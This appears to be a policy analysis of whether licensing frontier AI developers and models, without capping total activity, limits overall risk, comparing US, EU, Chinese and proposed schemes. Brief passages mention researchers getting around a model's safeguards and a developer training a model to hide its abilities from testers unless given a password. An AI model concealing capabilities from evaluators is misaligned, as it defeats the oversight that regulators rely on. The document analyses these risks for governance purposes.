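# Licensing Who May Build Advanced AI Without Capping the Total: Does It Limit Overall Risk?

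## What a licence limits and what it leaves open

Under a licensing regime for advanced AI, a developer must get a government's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The idea gained ground in 2023, when US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licences for advanced models. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a regime, the chief executives of two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also publicly supported approval in advance.

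Most of these proposals govern who may build and on what conditions. They do not cap the number of companies that may qualify, how capable the models may become or how much work the models may do. Whether such a regime can still limit the total risk from AI activity is disputed.

### What a licence does

The US *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence to include permits, certificates, registrations and any other form of permission. Under the act, licensing includes refusing, suspending and withdrawing a permission and attaching conditions to it.

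Writers on AI usually use "licence" to mean official permission that a developer must have in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on safety standards for the most capable models, describes how licensing works in air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking. A company must get permission first, then report regularly to the government and follow rules that make the activity safer. The main alternative is to let companies act without permission and punish breaches later.

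A licensing agency screens applicants and rejects those who cannot show that they meet the standard. It attaches conditions, such as protecting the model against theft or testing it for dangerous abilities. It also keeps influence over the company afterwards because it can revoke the licence, as EU supervisors can with the licence a bank needs to operate. A licence can cover a company, which may then do many things under it, or a single activity, so that each new model needs its own.

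None of these powers sets the number of licences, because every applicant who meets the conditions gets one. This is entry licensing, which controls who may take part and on what conditions, but does not limit the total activity of all licensees.

### Other things a government can limit

Entry is one of several things a government can restrict, and each of the others has a rough counterpart on the road.

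| Kind of limit | What it restricts | On the road | In AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry licensing | Who may take part, and on what conditions | The driving test | Permission to train a frontier model |
| Per-unit standard | The safety of each licensee, model or machine, taken on its own | Brake and crash standards for each car | Safety tests that each model must pass |
| Size limit | One system or one training run | A maximum weight for any one lorry | A maximum amount of computation for any one run |
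| Pace limit | How fast capability may rise | A ceiling on yearly growth in the number of vehicles (the nearest counterpart) | A waiting period before a new model may help build the next |
| Aggregate cap | A quantity summed over everybody | A fixed number of vehicles for the whole country | A ceiling on the research computing of all companies together |

Only the aggregate cap limits the total. Ten companies that each train a model at the size limit do ten times as much training as one, and a pace limit delays a given level of capability but does not prevent it. The other rules do not limit exposure, the amount of activity that carries risk. For cars, the natural measure of exposure is miles driven. For AI, it could be the number of developers, models, running copies or months in operation, and the choice matters a good deal.

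A size limit forbids training runs above a certain size, which makes it different from the compute thresholds already in AI law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer who crosses it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds, but the threshold does not forbid a run a hundred times larger. The paper recommends using thresholds this way, as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is easy to measure early but is only a crude proxy for risk.

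### Driving as an example

In the United States anyone who passes the test and meets the other conditions can have a driving licence, and any car that meets the safety standards can go on sale. No authority decides how many cars there should be or how far people should drive them. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the national roads agency, keeps a record that runs back to 1900. These three years come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026):

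| Year | Licensed drivers | Miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1949 | 59.3 million | 424 billion | 7.13 | 30,246 |
| 1972 | 118.4 million | 1,260 billion | 4.41 | 55,600 |
| 2024 | 239.8 million | 3,294 billion | 1.19 | 39,254 |

Between 1949 and 1972, US road deaths per mile driven fell by 38%, but people drove three times as far, so the number of deaths rose by 84%, to the highest on record. After 1972, miles driven grew by a factor of 2.6 while the death rate fell by almost three quarters, so fewer people died. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that deaths fell again in 2025, to 36,640, although people drove 0.9% further than the year before.

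Total US road deaths have mostly fallen for half a century under licences and vehicle standards, but the rules did not require the fall. The 2024 total was still higher than the 1949 total, even though the death rate per mile driven was one sixth as high. Better roads and emergency medicine also helped make driving safer. Because the US population more than doubled between 1949 and 2024, any given resident's chance of dying on the road fell. That chance is arguably the best measure for road deaths, but it is less reassuring for a harm that could strike everybody at once.

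Less exposure usually means less harm, but only if the remaining activity is no more dangerous than before. During the Second World War the US government rationed petrol and tyres, and between 1941 and 1943 miles driven fell by 38%. Traffic deaths fell by 40%, while the death rate per mile hardly changed. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, miles driven fell by 11% but deaths rose by 7%, because the rate jumped from 1.11 to 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles.

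Singapore does limit the number of vehicles, by requiring buyers to have a certificate of entitlement (COE) and controlling how many certificates exist. *Injection of Additional COE Quota with Reduced Usage & ERP 2.0 Transition* (2024), an announcement by the country's Land Transport Authority, kept the permitted growth rate at zero for most categories of vehicle until the end of January 2028, as it had been since 2018. Drivers still have to pass a test, so a licence and a cap can work together.

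Even so, the cap limits the number of vehicles, and the government's real concern is congestion. The same number of cars can travel more or fewer miles, so Singapore also charges drivers for using busy roads. Total mileage fell by about 6% between 2019 and 2023, and LTA cited that fall, along with better charging technology, when it decided to add up to about 20,000 certificates over several years. An aggregate cap always applies to something officials can count, which may track the harm closely or loosely, and officials can also raise the cap.

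### How companies make and use a frontier model

The stages of an AI model's life determine where a licence could apply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, starts with developers collecting and cleaning enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can copy and run the model. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses, and they combine it with other software, such as a chat window, to make a product. Running the trained model, called inference, uses compute every time. The company's own staff normally use a new model first, for a period of weeks or months according to *Risk Reporting for Developers'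 Internal AI Model Use* (2026). The company may then release the model, either as an online service that keeps the weights on the company's own servers or as an "open-weight" model that anybody can download and nobody can recall. Other developers may also train models on its outputs, a process called distillation, which transfers part of the model's ability without transferring its weights.

A government could require a licence at several of these points. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the computing cluster, the training run and deployment. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A single licence could also set conditions for every stage. *Certified Safe* borrows from US aircraft certification. A company would need authorisation to begin any training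 run above a large compute threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would specify where and how the company could deploy it, and which safety measures had to stay in place afterwards.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would introduce licensing more gradually. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. As the risks rose, companies would have to assess them before a run, and eventually they might need approval, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

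A licence that applies only on release comes too late if someone steals the weights beforehand, and never applies if the company only uses the model internally. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives both as reasons to license development as well as deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies can use their best models to speed up AI research, so private decisions affect which systems the public sees later, and when. The paper also finds that current rules do not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", so a working internal system can escape regulation.

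At each of these gates, the regulator assesses one data centre, one training run or one model. A licence condition could restrict how many copies of a model a company runs, but it would not limit the number of companies or how many models each has.

### The harms in question

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from ordinary unreliability to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society, and the examples they discuss are the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the danger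 of large-scale harm from particular models.)

These harms depend on exposure in different ways. Misuse grows with the number of people who can access a capable model and the number of models whose safeguards might fail. Loss of control might take only one system, perhaps one that its developer never released, so the number of users may matter less than the number of highly capable systems and how long they run. A per-unit standard is least suited to harm spread across society. Every model on the market could pass every test, and every company could comply with its licence, while the models' combined use weakened demand for young writers and programmers.

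*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) takes its title from bank supervision, where "macro-prudential" rules protect the financial system as a whole and not just each bank. It lists the "correlated build-up of risk" across the frontier AI sector as a separate systemic failure, alongside misuse and loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how to decide whether an aggregate risk is acceptable when some of its parts are harder to measure than others and the parts depend on one another.

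### The question, and three answers to it

Licensing that sets a standard for each unit of AI activity, without capping the amount of activity, does not bound total risk, even if every company that trains or releases a frontier model holds a licence and meets every condition. Total risk here means the chance, or the expected amount, of serious harm from all AI activity together. It is bounded if it cannot pass some level unless somebody breaks a rule. US road deaths have fallen since 1972 but have no such bound, whereas the number of vehicles in Singapore is bounded for as long as the government maintains the quota. Total risk is roughly the risk per unit of activity multiplied by exposure, and a per-unit standard acts only on the risk per unit. Assuming full compliance also favours licensing, since total risk includes whatever unlicensed developers and thieves do.

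Some writers think licensing each developer and each model is enough, because few companies can afford to build the most dangerous models and a strict standard could keep the risk from each of them very small. Others expect total risk to rise anyway as models, copies and capabilities multiply, so they want governments to also limit total compute, capability or the pace of progress.

A third group rejects both licences and caps. It fears that licences would give control of the field to the companies already in it. Supporters of licensing acknowledge this danger, and one of them, Smith, warns that excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. The third group also expects caps to deprive society of useful technology, and would prefer governments to punish harmful uses and strengthen defences against them.

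## Which AI licensing schemes exist, and what they leave unlimited

No AI rule in force in the United States, the European Union or China requires a company to get permission before it trains a powerful model. Where governments control entry, they do so when a company wants to offer a model to the public. China has a formal system for this. In the United States, officials spent part of the summer of 2026 deciding when two companies could release their newest models, shortly after the president signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

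### The US approvals of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Trump administration, which had promised to spare AI companies from burdensome rules, prepared an executive order. Some officials publicly compared their plan to the FDA, the agency that approves new medicines, calling it an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The president called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

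The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed in revised form on 2 June, sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model with extensive knowledge of biological weapons but ordinary hacking abilities would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI. It also does not limit the number of covered models or how widely people may use them.

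But ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred it from exporting Mythos, or another new model called Fable, without a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter treated any access by a foreign person as an export, even if that person worked for Anthropic inside the US. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody. Press reports traced the letter to a warning from another US company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could reach the models' full hacking abilities.

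The department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its export bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order, so other developers could not read it to learn how to avoid a similar one.

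In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 but did not mention an exemption for Fable. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Public access returned the next day, after an interruption of almost three weeks.

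On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) cited a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The limited preview began on 26 June. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions, and OpenAI set the general launch for the next day.

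For about two weeks, officials had a say over how many customers could use GPT-5.6. This limited exposure, and no other American episode came as close to doing so. The limit ended when the restrictions did, and it covered only the release, so OpenAI's own staff could use the model as much as they liked throughout.

Agencies designed the voluntary framework by the start of August, as the June order required. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day officials were due to brief them. The White House has kept the text confidential. CBS News noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place, although Altman announced that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model. That month Americans for Responsible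 Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. They argued that a process giving the government first access to frontier models also gives it the power to deny the public access. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things nobody outside the process knew.

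### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner had already made the fullest case that the US licenses models in practice, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does. His argument depends on the threat behind officials' request that OpenAI limit its launch. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's two best models had been forced off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been planning to open the model to everyone that day. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, drew the same conclusion, because the request to OpenAI suggested that officials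 had a policy for the whole industry rather than one aimed only at Anthropic.

The administration rejects this description. After Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official said any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary, and the June order ruled out mandatory licensing.

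That reply is hard to reconcile with the letter to Anthropic, which explicitly required a licence. The order's disclaimer is also narrower than the official suggested. It prevents anyone from reading the section on frontier models as a source of licensing power, but it does not remove powers that the Commerce Department claims under export law. The official has a better case on GPT-5.6, since nobody has pointed to a law that obliged OpenAI to wait. The main question is whether a company could have refused without suffering for it. OpenAI agreed, so the summer's events do not answer it. Later reviews are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have delayed or changed any release since.

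Conner's main worry is that a president could use such discretion against opponents. Whether he or the White House is right would make little difference to total risk, because officials looked at one model at a time, asked whether it was safe enough to release, and eventually approved it. Nobody asked how many models of that ability the country should have, and a company that satisfied the reviewers could start on a more capable one the next day. The reviewers also have few resources. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the Commerce Department's centre for assessing AI safety gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and no longer regularly publishes its research.

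### Rules that involve no permission

Other schemes ask companies to manage their own risks and report on it. The lightest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it with the president on 29 September 2026. It has no legal weight, although Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the president called it "morally binding". The one-page text recommends four layers of control and suggests that Congress or regulators might one day make them binding.

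According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's summary, the companies agreed to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to prevent models from accessing systems they should not reach. An internal team checks that these controls work, and outsiders check the company.

The administration and the companies set dates for this at a meeting in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of it. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The Accord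 gives no official the power to refuse a model. If an auditor found that a company had ignored its own standards, the company would decide what to do about it.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it does not require developers to get approval before launching a model. A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute must notify the European Commission but does not have to wait for a reply. After launch, the Commission can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it for not complying. Developers take on extra duties for each model above the threshold, but the Act does not limit how many such models there can be.

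Three American states also have laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws are recent. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, records that Illinois's governor signed an AI safety law in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains a federal bill that would override parts of the state laws, classes them as laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The state can penalise a company that fails to do so, but no state official decides whether a model may go on sale.

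### The FRONTIER Act: a licence for auditors

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a federal bill whose sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would license the organisations that check AI developers, but not the developers themselves.

The bill's duties grow with a company's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when releasing it. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), which would assess it continuously and could see its unredacted records at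 any time.

Only the IVOs would need a licence, which a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would grant. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an applicant to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified fell short, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if technical progress made the IVO's methods obsolete. Auditors would therefore risk their licences by being lenient, whereas they have nothing to lose under the Accord.

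The bill would also let the government stop work on a model in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, even if the company never offered the model to the public. A provisional order would need a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

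No other federal authority could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for officials to repeat the improvised measures of June 2026, although they might still try to justify an export control on other grounds, such as espionage.

The bill's safety standard does not cap the risk from even a single model. It treats mitigation as "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model may carry more risk and still pass. The test also does not change when other companies release similar models. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A series of smaller accidents would never meet that definition, whatever their total harm. An emergency order would need a finding about a particular model,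 so a general rise in the number or ability of models would not be enough.

The bill may not advance in its present form. The legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*) listed it in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what shape AI legislation would now take. If the bill has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

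### China's registry

China has the most established system of entry control for AI. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, it must complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that companies apply through local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a separate registration.

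"Filing" works more like an application than a notice. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's officials had cut the average wait to two months by guiding companies through the process one at a time. Neither the wait nor the guidance would be necessary if companies only had to send in a form.

The registry nearly tripled in sixteen months, from 302 services at the end of 2024 to 868 at the end of April 2026. According to the regulator's figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 446 services completed the national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The CAC announced another 48 for January and February 2026 and, as Digital Policy Alert records, 72 for March and April. By the end of April there were also 530 registered apps that call somebody else's model.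 In July the CAC announced filings for seven more services, which run on the phone itself.

Officials have not tried to limit the number of models. Beijing's government presented its 216 filed models, the most of any Chinese city, as an achievement. The CAC does act against products that break the rules. According to Merits & Tree, the first stage of a clean-up campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 of them. It is unclear how many had skipped the filing and how many had broken another rule.

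The number of services is only a rough guide to danger, since one very capable model could matter more than hundreds of customer-service bots. The filing rule may leave a more serious gap for catastrophic risk. It is meant for services that can sway the public, so a company could train a far more capable model, use it only for its own research and never need to file. Still, China is an example of entry licensing that the authorities take seriously. They examine each service and can keep it off the market, but the total still rises because there is no quota.

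The table compares the schemes. "Gate" here means a point at which a company must wait for somebody's permission.

| Scheme | Gate | Per-unit standard | Aggregate cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US voluntary review (order of 2 June 2026, August framework) | None in law; critics see one in practice | Classified hacking test decides which models are covered; the rest is confidential | No |
| US export controls on Mythos and Fable (12–30 June 2026) | Export licence from the Commerce Department | None public; the controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards | No |
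| GPT-5.6 limited preview (26 June to early July 2026) | Informal; officials approved each customer, according to Altman | None public | No, only a temporary limit on one model's customers |
| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | None | Each company's own controls, with an external auditor | No |
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | None; the developer notifies the Commission | Evaluate each model and reduce its risks | No |
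| California, New York and Illinois laws | None | Duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licence for auditors only; emergency suspension of a model | Each model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk | No |
| China's generative AI filing | Security assessment and filing before public launch | Assessment of each service | No |

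## The case that licensing each developer and model is enough

The case for licensing without a cap is that there are few frontier developers, a strict standard can impose a ceiling, regulators can withdraw licences, and a cap would prevent useful work.

### Why permission should come before training

Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that punishing harm afterwards would work badly for frontier models. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer does not know about, and users sometimes discover them only after release. Safeguards against misuse often fail. Models also spread quickly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, after which no penalty could have recalled them.

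One proposal would require a licence to release a frontier model widely, which a developer would keep for as long as it met a set of safety standards. The proposal also makes a case for licensing development, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

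Some other fields already work this way. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. Most people who handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

Anderljung's group would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities. In 2023 they thought licensing existing models could burden developers more than the risks justified. Their suggested safety standards include avoiding large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next, which would limit each developer's pace.

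### An approval process, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* turns this idea into a detailed procedure for any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations. A board of officials and independent experts would oversee each project, and the company would need the agency's approval before each new stage.

| Stage | What the company must provide | What the agency can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
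| Planning | An estimate of the training compute | Exempt projects below the threshold, with exceptions for unusual designs |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a training schedule, forecasts of its abilities, safety measures and proof that the data centre is secure | Refuse permission to train |
| During training | Test results from unfinished versions of the model, and a plan for proving that the final one is safe | Demand tighter security or pause the run |
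| Before deployment | Evidence that the model meets each requirement | Ask for more evidence or withhold approval |
| After deployment | Regular new tests and reports of incidents | Inspect, fine, or suspend or revoke the approval |

A model can't be tested before it is trained, so the decision on whether to allow training depends heavily on the company's forecasts. The company predicts, within a stated margin, how well the model will perform at several points during the run, and the agency bases its safety and security requirements on those predictions. If the results fall outside the margin, the company has to revise its forecasts and may have to add protection. The board could halt a run if, for example, the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further. Companies would have a reason to forecast honestly, because an overestimate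 would mean paying for unnecessary safeguards and an underestimate could lead to a pause.

After training, the agency gets full access to the model. It repeats some of the company's experiments, and it can keep secret which ones it will choose.

If the model fails a requirement, the board can ask for further evidence. If the model cannot meet the requirement, the company can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use without that requirement. A refusal would therefore often lead to more work or a more limited release, and only sometimes end the project.

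### Licences tied to compute, and a power to block releases

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, ties his scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* to training compute. A company would eventually have to make a structured argument that a planned training run was acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power plants do. If regulators could not be sure the risks were low enough, the run should not go ahead. Regulators could later use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the model's release.

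Belfield also wants to make unlicensed training difficult as well as illegal. Governments would let a company acquire a large stock of advanced chips only if it followed the rules. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and could send coded challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense if progress depended on better algorithms, or if companies could spread a frontier run across many sites.

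In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because he feared that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped convince him that those dangers had arrived. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Under his proposal, an independent body would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

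OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that proposal could not block a release.

The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more cautious and gives lawmakers a range of options for blocking models. An agency could fine a company, stop it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The company would not need permission to train. The agency would intervene when something is wrong, so its power would be weaker than the approval process in *Certified Safe*.

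### Few companies can afford frontier training

Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies, each carrying out one or two frontier training runs a year. With at most about 20 runs a year, officials could examine each one closely. He estimates that by 2030 a run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. On this view, the market limits the number of developers, so the government does not need to. *Certified Safe* sorts the obstacles to its scheme by difficulty and calls the danger of having too many firms to regulate "shallow".

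But training a model as good as today's best gets cheaper every year. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 250 over four years. The report cites an estimate that training a model with the abilities implied by its threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030.

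This leaves the regulator with a bad choice. If it keeps the threshold where it is, it will eventually have to license anyone with a few chips. If it raises the threshold, as Belfield expects, there will still be few licensees, but only because the scheme no longer covers older levels of ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model exists. *Certified Safe* rates this problem as "deep".

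Anthropic's framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It suggests adding a threshold based on models' abilities later, as training gets cheaper. Until then, the framework would not cover a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

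### A strict standard can act as a ceiling

A demanding licensing standard could keep a whole class of models off the market without limiting the number of licences. If no developer could show that a model able to design new pathogens was safe to release, for example, no such model would get a licence until somebody found a convincing way to make it safe. Requiring a licence for training could also stop companies from building such models. This is probably the best argument that licensing can hold down total risk, because it applies however many companies seek licences.

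This case depends on the regulator's ability to recognise a dangerous model. *Certified Safe* compares this with rocket launches, for which the US Federal Aviation Administration limits expected casualties to one per 10,000 launches. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for most risks from AI. *Certified Safe* rates two parts of its own scheme as "deep" problems: writing a complete list of requirements, and proving that a model meets them. A company might also cheat, for example by training a model to hide its abilities from testers unless they enter a password, or by secretly using an unapproved model internally.

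The regulator must also be willing to refuse licenses. The FRONTIER Act would weigh benefits against risks, which would allow more risk as models became more useful.

### A cap would also cut useful work

Supporters of licensing point out that AI can reduce some of the risks it creates. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers, but it can also help the software's owners fix the flaws first. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests defenders could gain more than attackers if they can use such tools to find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Anthropic wants the US cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each within seven days. It also wants governments to fund AI tools that write repairs, and to use AI to develop treatments for new pathogens faster.

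All this work requires a lot of computing. A cap on total compute would restrict hospitals and security teams as well as criminals, unless officials decided who should get the limited supply. A licence can be more selective. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a plan by four US senators reproduced in the AGORA policy database, would offer licences in tiers. A developer could release a low-risk model with open weights, but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

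The argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for other dangers. Amodei notes that attackers using biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders, so wider use of AI might not make up for the added risk. Anthropic also acknowledges that plans for helping society withstand a loss of control over AI are less developed than plans for biological and cyber threats.

### Could a regulator refuse a safe model because there are already too many?

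Licensing also lets the government respond as risks grow, by withdrawing licences or refusing the next application, although withdrawal cannot recall open weights.

Withdrawing a model that turns out to be dangerous only enforces the standard for that model. To limit the total, the regulator would sometimes have to refuse a license to a company whose model had passed every test, because too many models of that kind were already in use. The regulator would then be capping total activity case by case, without publishing a figure.

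None of the proposals clearly gives a regulator this power, and several rule it out. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a developer earns and keeps a licence by meeting the safety standards. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator must decide whether to permit training "solely on the basis of this document", an application that describes a single model. The senators' evaluators "would only consider" whether a model had sufficient safeguards against four named risks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are limited in the same way. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models, but again on safety grounds.

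Anthropic's framework is the most explicit. One of its suggested safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and let it respond only to specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Another would hold all models of equal ability to the same standard, so the agency could not refuse a tenth model because it had already approved nine others of the same ability.

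Belfield's scheme leaves the most room to limit the total, because it does not define how low the risk of a run must be and it gives governments control over access to chips. Governments could in theory slow the supply of chips to everyone, but Belfield makes access depend on whether a company follows the rules and does not suggest using it for that purpose.

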